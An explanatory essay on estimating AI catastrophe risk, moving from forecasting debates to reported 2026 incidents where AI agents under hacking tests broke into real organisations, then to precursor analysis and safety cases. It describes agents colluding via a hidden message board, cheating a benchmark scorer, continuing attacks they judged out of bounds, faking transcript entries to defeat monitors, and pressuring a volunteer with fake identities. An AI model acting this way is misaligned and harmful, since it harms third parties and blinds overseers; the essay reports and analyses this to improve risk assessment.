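The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. A company might build dangerous AI without strong incentives to do so, or a person might deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. If these other routes together had a 2% chance, the total would be between 5.1% and 7.1%, depending on how much they overlap with Carlsmith's. Adding premises tends to lower the product, which makes it more important to consider what happens when one of them is false.

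### The case against using these numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They would give weight to a forecast based on a suitable record of past cases, a tested theory, or the judgment of people with proven skill at that kind of question. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. There is no similar class of past events for human extinction from AI, and no tested theory linking an AI system's design to that outcome. Carlsmith's premises help people organise their opinions, but they are not such a theory.

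That leaves skill, which nobody can measure on this question. If the world reaches 2030 without an AI catastrophe, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.003 to 1, because they gave it a probability of 99.99% and the experts gave it 99.65%. It would take about 880 independent questions like this one, all resolving without a catastrophe, to favour them by 20 to 1. Cooke's seed questions can't measure this skill either, because they concern more common events.

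Superforecasters have a good record on short-term political questions, and combining forecasts improves accuracy. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But this evidence comes from ordinary questions, and the near-zero correlations don't suggest that the accuracy extends to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the accuracy of the numbers.

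### The number behind a decision

The best reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. As Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris, people who make decisions on complex topics rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by a tenth. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people would cause about 800 million deaths. If the government values each life at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when

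risk × 0.1 × $800 trillion > $10 billion

which means a risk above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It doesn't need to know whether the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12% is closer to the truth, because both are far above the threshold.

Stated numbers also make disagreements easier to see, because one person who calls the risk "high" may mean 2% and another 40%. People who disagree about the risk may still agree about what to do. According to Hadshar, when superforecasters and experts were asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent global disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

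Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Many precautions meet this test, such as better defences against cyberattack. But the test rules out any precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is substantial, just as assuming a near-zero risk would.

Their objection is harder to answer when applied to the rule's effect. The calculation assumed that the rule removes a tenth of the risk, a figure that no record or tested theory supports either. If the rule removed only 1/10,000 of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1 in 8,000 to 12.5%, and the rule would fail on both groups' medians.

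## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, but some smaller AI failures are already on record. In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, and they usually switch off some safeguards to see its full ability.

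### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from message logs and about 1,300 transcripts. Two of its authors work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

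OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found the message board during that search. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

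A failure rate per agent describes the break-ins badly. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the attackers were 2.3% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated joined in. Testing agents one at a time would have missed the problem, just as testing one Waymo car at one dark traffic light would have missed Waymo's. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, even with much more time.

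The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### One testing company, four developers

The attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic groups these into three incidents, all linked to test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In another, a model published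 a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

Other developers had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports one break-in during a test by Irregular, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed another, separate from the one at Hugging Face. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google's model broke into three companies in May.

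The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in tests it ran itself. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unapproved action against real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm.

| Tests | Real organisations entered | Irregular involved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face and others | No |
| Anthropic, from April | 3 | Yes |
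| Google, May | 3 | Yes |
| Meta, disclosed in August | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI, disclosed in August | 1 | Yes |
| AISI, July | None confirmed | No |

The four rows for Irregular add up to eight, but there were probably fewer separate victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several customers attacked the same website, which had the same name as the fictional company.

Irregular argues that all the later disclosures concern one underlying issue and aren't materially separate incidents. A critic quoted by The Record replied that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. An analyst estimating how often testers configure an environment wrongly should count the shared fault once, like the tsunami at Fukushima, but should count every organisation entered when estimating the harm. Even one may be too low a count of the faults, because Irregular traces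 the issue to a single test scenario and Anthropic describes three.

Four companies with separate safety programmes depended on the same outside firm's network settings. A risk estimate that treated the four as independent would have made simultaneous failures look extremely unlikely.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented its incidents: testing for internet access beforehand, watching the runs live, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. These checks probably seemed less urgent because neither company knew that the machines were online. The same false belief weakened the models' own restraint, because the prompt told them that they had no internet access and they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise.

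Like Anthropic's incidents, those outside Irregular also involved blocked tasks. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. Blocked tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents took unapproved action even though they had the instructions they needed.

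### What the earlier estimates had covered

Neither SaferAI's cyberattack models nor GovAI's model of computer worms could give a probability for a break-in that nobody had ordered.

The developers' own plans were a poor fit too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered the company's released models. It also sometimes covered models in internal use, for risks from getting around oversight. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model under test that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the framework barely covered it, if at all.

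OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on 20 July that internal use of a long-running model had produced failures its pre-release tests hadn't captured. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It had recognized the hazard but underestimated its size, so its mistake was closer to the one about wave height at Fukushima than to a missing scenario.

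Anthropic rated the risk from its own models as "very low" in July and "low" in September. Nobody can check such ratings against events without a stated rate and number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Many people would call that rate very low, but a company that carries out 141,006 runs at that rate has a 99.8% chance of at least one break-in.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's incident provides the best data for estimating a rate, because AISI reported how many runs each of the main models had. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet that AISI hadn't approved. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

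Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's two unapproved actions came from a single run and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for all the others, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved action | Rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10–36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1–15%) |
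| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

The overall figure of 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how often AISI chose to run Mythos 5.

These intervals assume independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, its model reused an access credential that another company's agent had left behind. The only failure in the second row therefore resulted partly from a failure in the first.

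Even a weak correlation between runs matters with this many of them. If the correlation were 0.05, 122 runs would give about as much information as 17 independent ones, by the formula for averaging correlated estimates. One failure in 17 independent runs gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of roughly 0.1% to 29%.

The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. It had chosen a hard task and hadn't told the agents to leave outside systems alone. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 is almost 2,000 times lower, although its tests also ran without the usual filters. Both rates can be correct because they describe different sets of tasks and test environments.

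To get a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need two more numbers. Suppose one agent task in 100,000 resembles AISI's challenge, and the usual filters stop 99% of the unapproved actions. The rate is then

0.082 × 0.00001 × 0.01 ≈ 8 in a billion tasks

If each of the two guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 0.08 to 800 in a billion. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, but it gives no failure rate for them. Measuring that rate would narrow the range far more than another hundred runs of the same challenge would.

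### From near misses to a probability

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Nuclear regulators quantify warnings from near misses with accident-precursor analysis, which estimates the probability that a near miss would have become an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done this for the country's reactors in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

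Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two emergency pumps fails, but the other works and the core is safe. The analyst reruns the plant's risk model with the power loss and the first pump's failure set to certain. Everything else keeps its usual chance of failing, after an allowance for shared causes. With the pump figures used earlier, the second pump had a 1.2% chance of failing as well. If the last backup fails 1 time in 100, the event had a probability of

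0.012 × 0.01 = 0.00012

of ending in core damage. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

Precursors are useful because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produced no accidents but 20 precursors, which had an average probability of 1 in 10,000 of leading to an accident. Counting accidents would give an estimate of zero, while the precursors would give an expected 0.002 accidents, or 2 per million reactor-years.

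OpenAI had precursors to study before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used an internal software store to communicate in May and later compromised it, which led to an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A precursor analysis in May would have meant identifying the barriers that still stood between those agents and an outside company, and estimating how likely each was to fail.

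Developers would first need to count their runs for an AI version of the programme. Anthropic and AISI have published exact totals, but the Hugging Face investigators give only "tens of thousands" of agents.

Developers would also have to report near misses, since the victims may not know about them. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its incidents, and neither had noticed the break-in. Harmless events are the main source of data for precursor analysis, but Google told reporters that its incidents didn't warrant disclosure because they caused no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, so Google may not have known before then.

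METR has proposed questions that an independent investigation should answer, including which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). An analyst would need the same information to decide which barriers to treat as failed.

The hardest part is modeling the barriers that remained. In the case of the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public project, we can use made-up numbers to illustrate. If a volunteer accepts such code one time in five, and accepted code reaches many users before anyone notices one time in ten, the near miss had a 2% chance of becoming a serious accident. Ten similar attempts a year would then cause one accident every five years on average. But fake identities that fool the volunteer may also reassure other users. If accepted code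 therefore reaches many users half the time, the same ten attempts would cause an average of one accident a year.

There is little real data on these barriers. One possible barrier is that a model stops when it recognises that a target is real. This happened in one of Anthropic's six runs. In four others, the model recognised that the target was real and continued. In the remaining run, Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Google says that its model stopped in all three of its cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but joined it anyway.

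Anthropic notes that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. In all four cases where a model stopped, it had already broken in. Stopping can limit the damage from a break-in, so it belongs late in the event tree and shouldn't reduce the estimated number of break-ins.

### A safety case with three barriers

At the end of September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer training that point towards safety cases. Safety cases are structured arguments that safety-critical industries have long used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

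The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines with three parts. Alignment training is meant to make the model behave as intended, for example by not rewarding it for cheating. Containment keeps the model inside its test environment. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, alerts a person and can pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not later use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

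Suppose each of the three barriers fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. Now add a shared cause that defeats all three once in 10,000 demands:

0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

The total is about a hundred times larger. Making every barrier ten times more reliable would then reduce the total by only about 1%, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would nearly halve it.

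In the Hugging Face attack, some agents broke out of their containers and could then make their transcripts show a different action from the one they had taken. A failure of containment can therefore disable a monitor that relies on the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler false entries. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, but this wouldn't correct entries that were false when they were recorded.

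An analyst can put this link into the calculation directly. If alignment training fails once in 100 demands, containment then fails once in 100, and monitoring fails half the time after a breakout, the result is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50 in a million

This is 50 times the figure for independent barriers, even without a cause that defeats all three at once. The first number may also be too low for difficult hacking tasks, since Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of AISI's runs.

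Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system after that attack and knew what had happened. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But with only one success in one attempt, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

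By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 demands without a joint failure to show that all three barriers fail together less than once in 10,000 demands. Deliberate attacks could supply some of those demands. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training systems. The company has also introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and no longer relies on containment alone. The most useful result from the escape exercises would be how often the monitors miss an escape that has already succeeded, because that measures two barriers failing together. If the attacking models and the monitors share blind spots, however, the measured rate will be too low.

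On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It suggests locating the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

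According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the company's published perplexity figures. Perplexity measures a model's ability, so it could show when a developer must provide evidence about its safeguards but not whether that evidence is good enough. If a threshold were based on monitoring, regulators could ask how many escapes were staged and what share the monitors missed.
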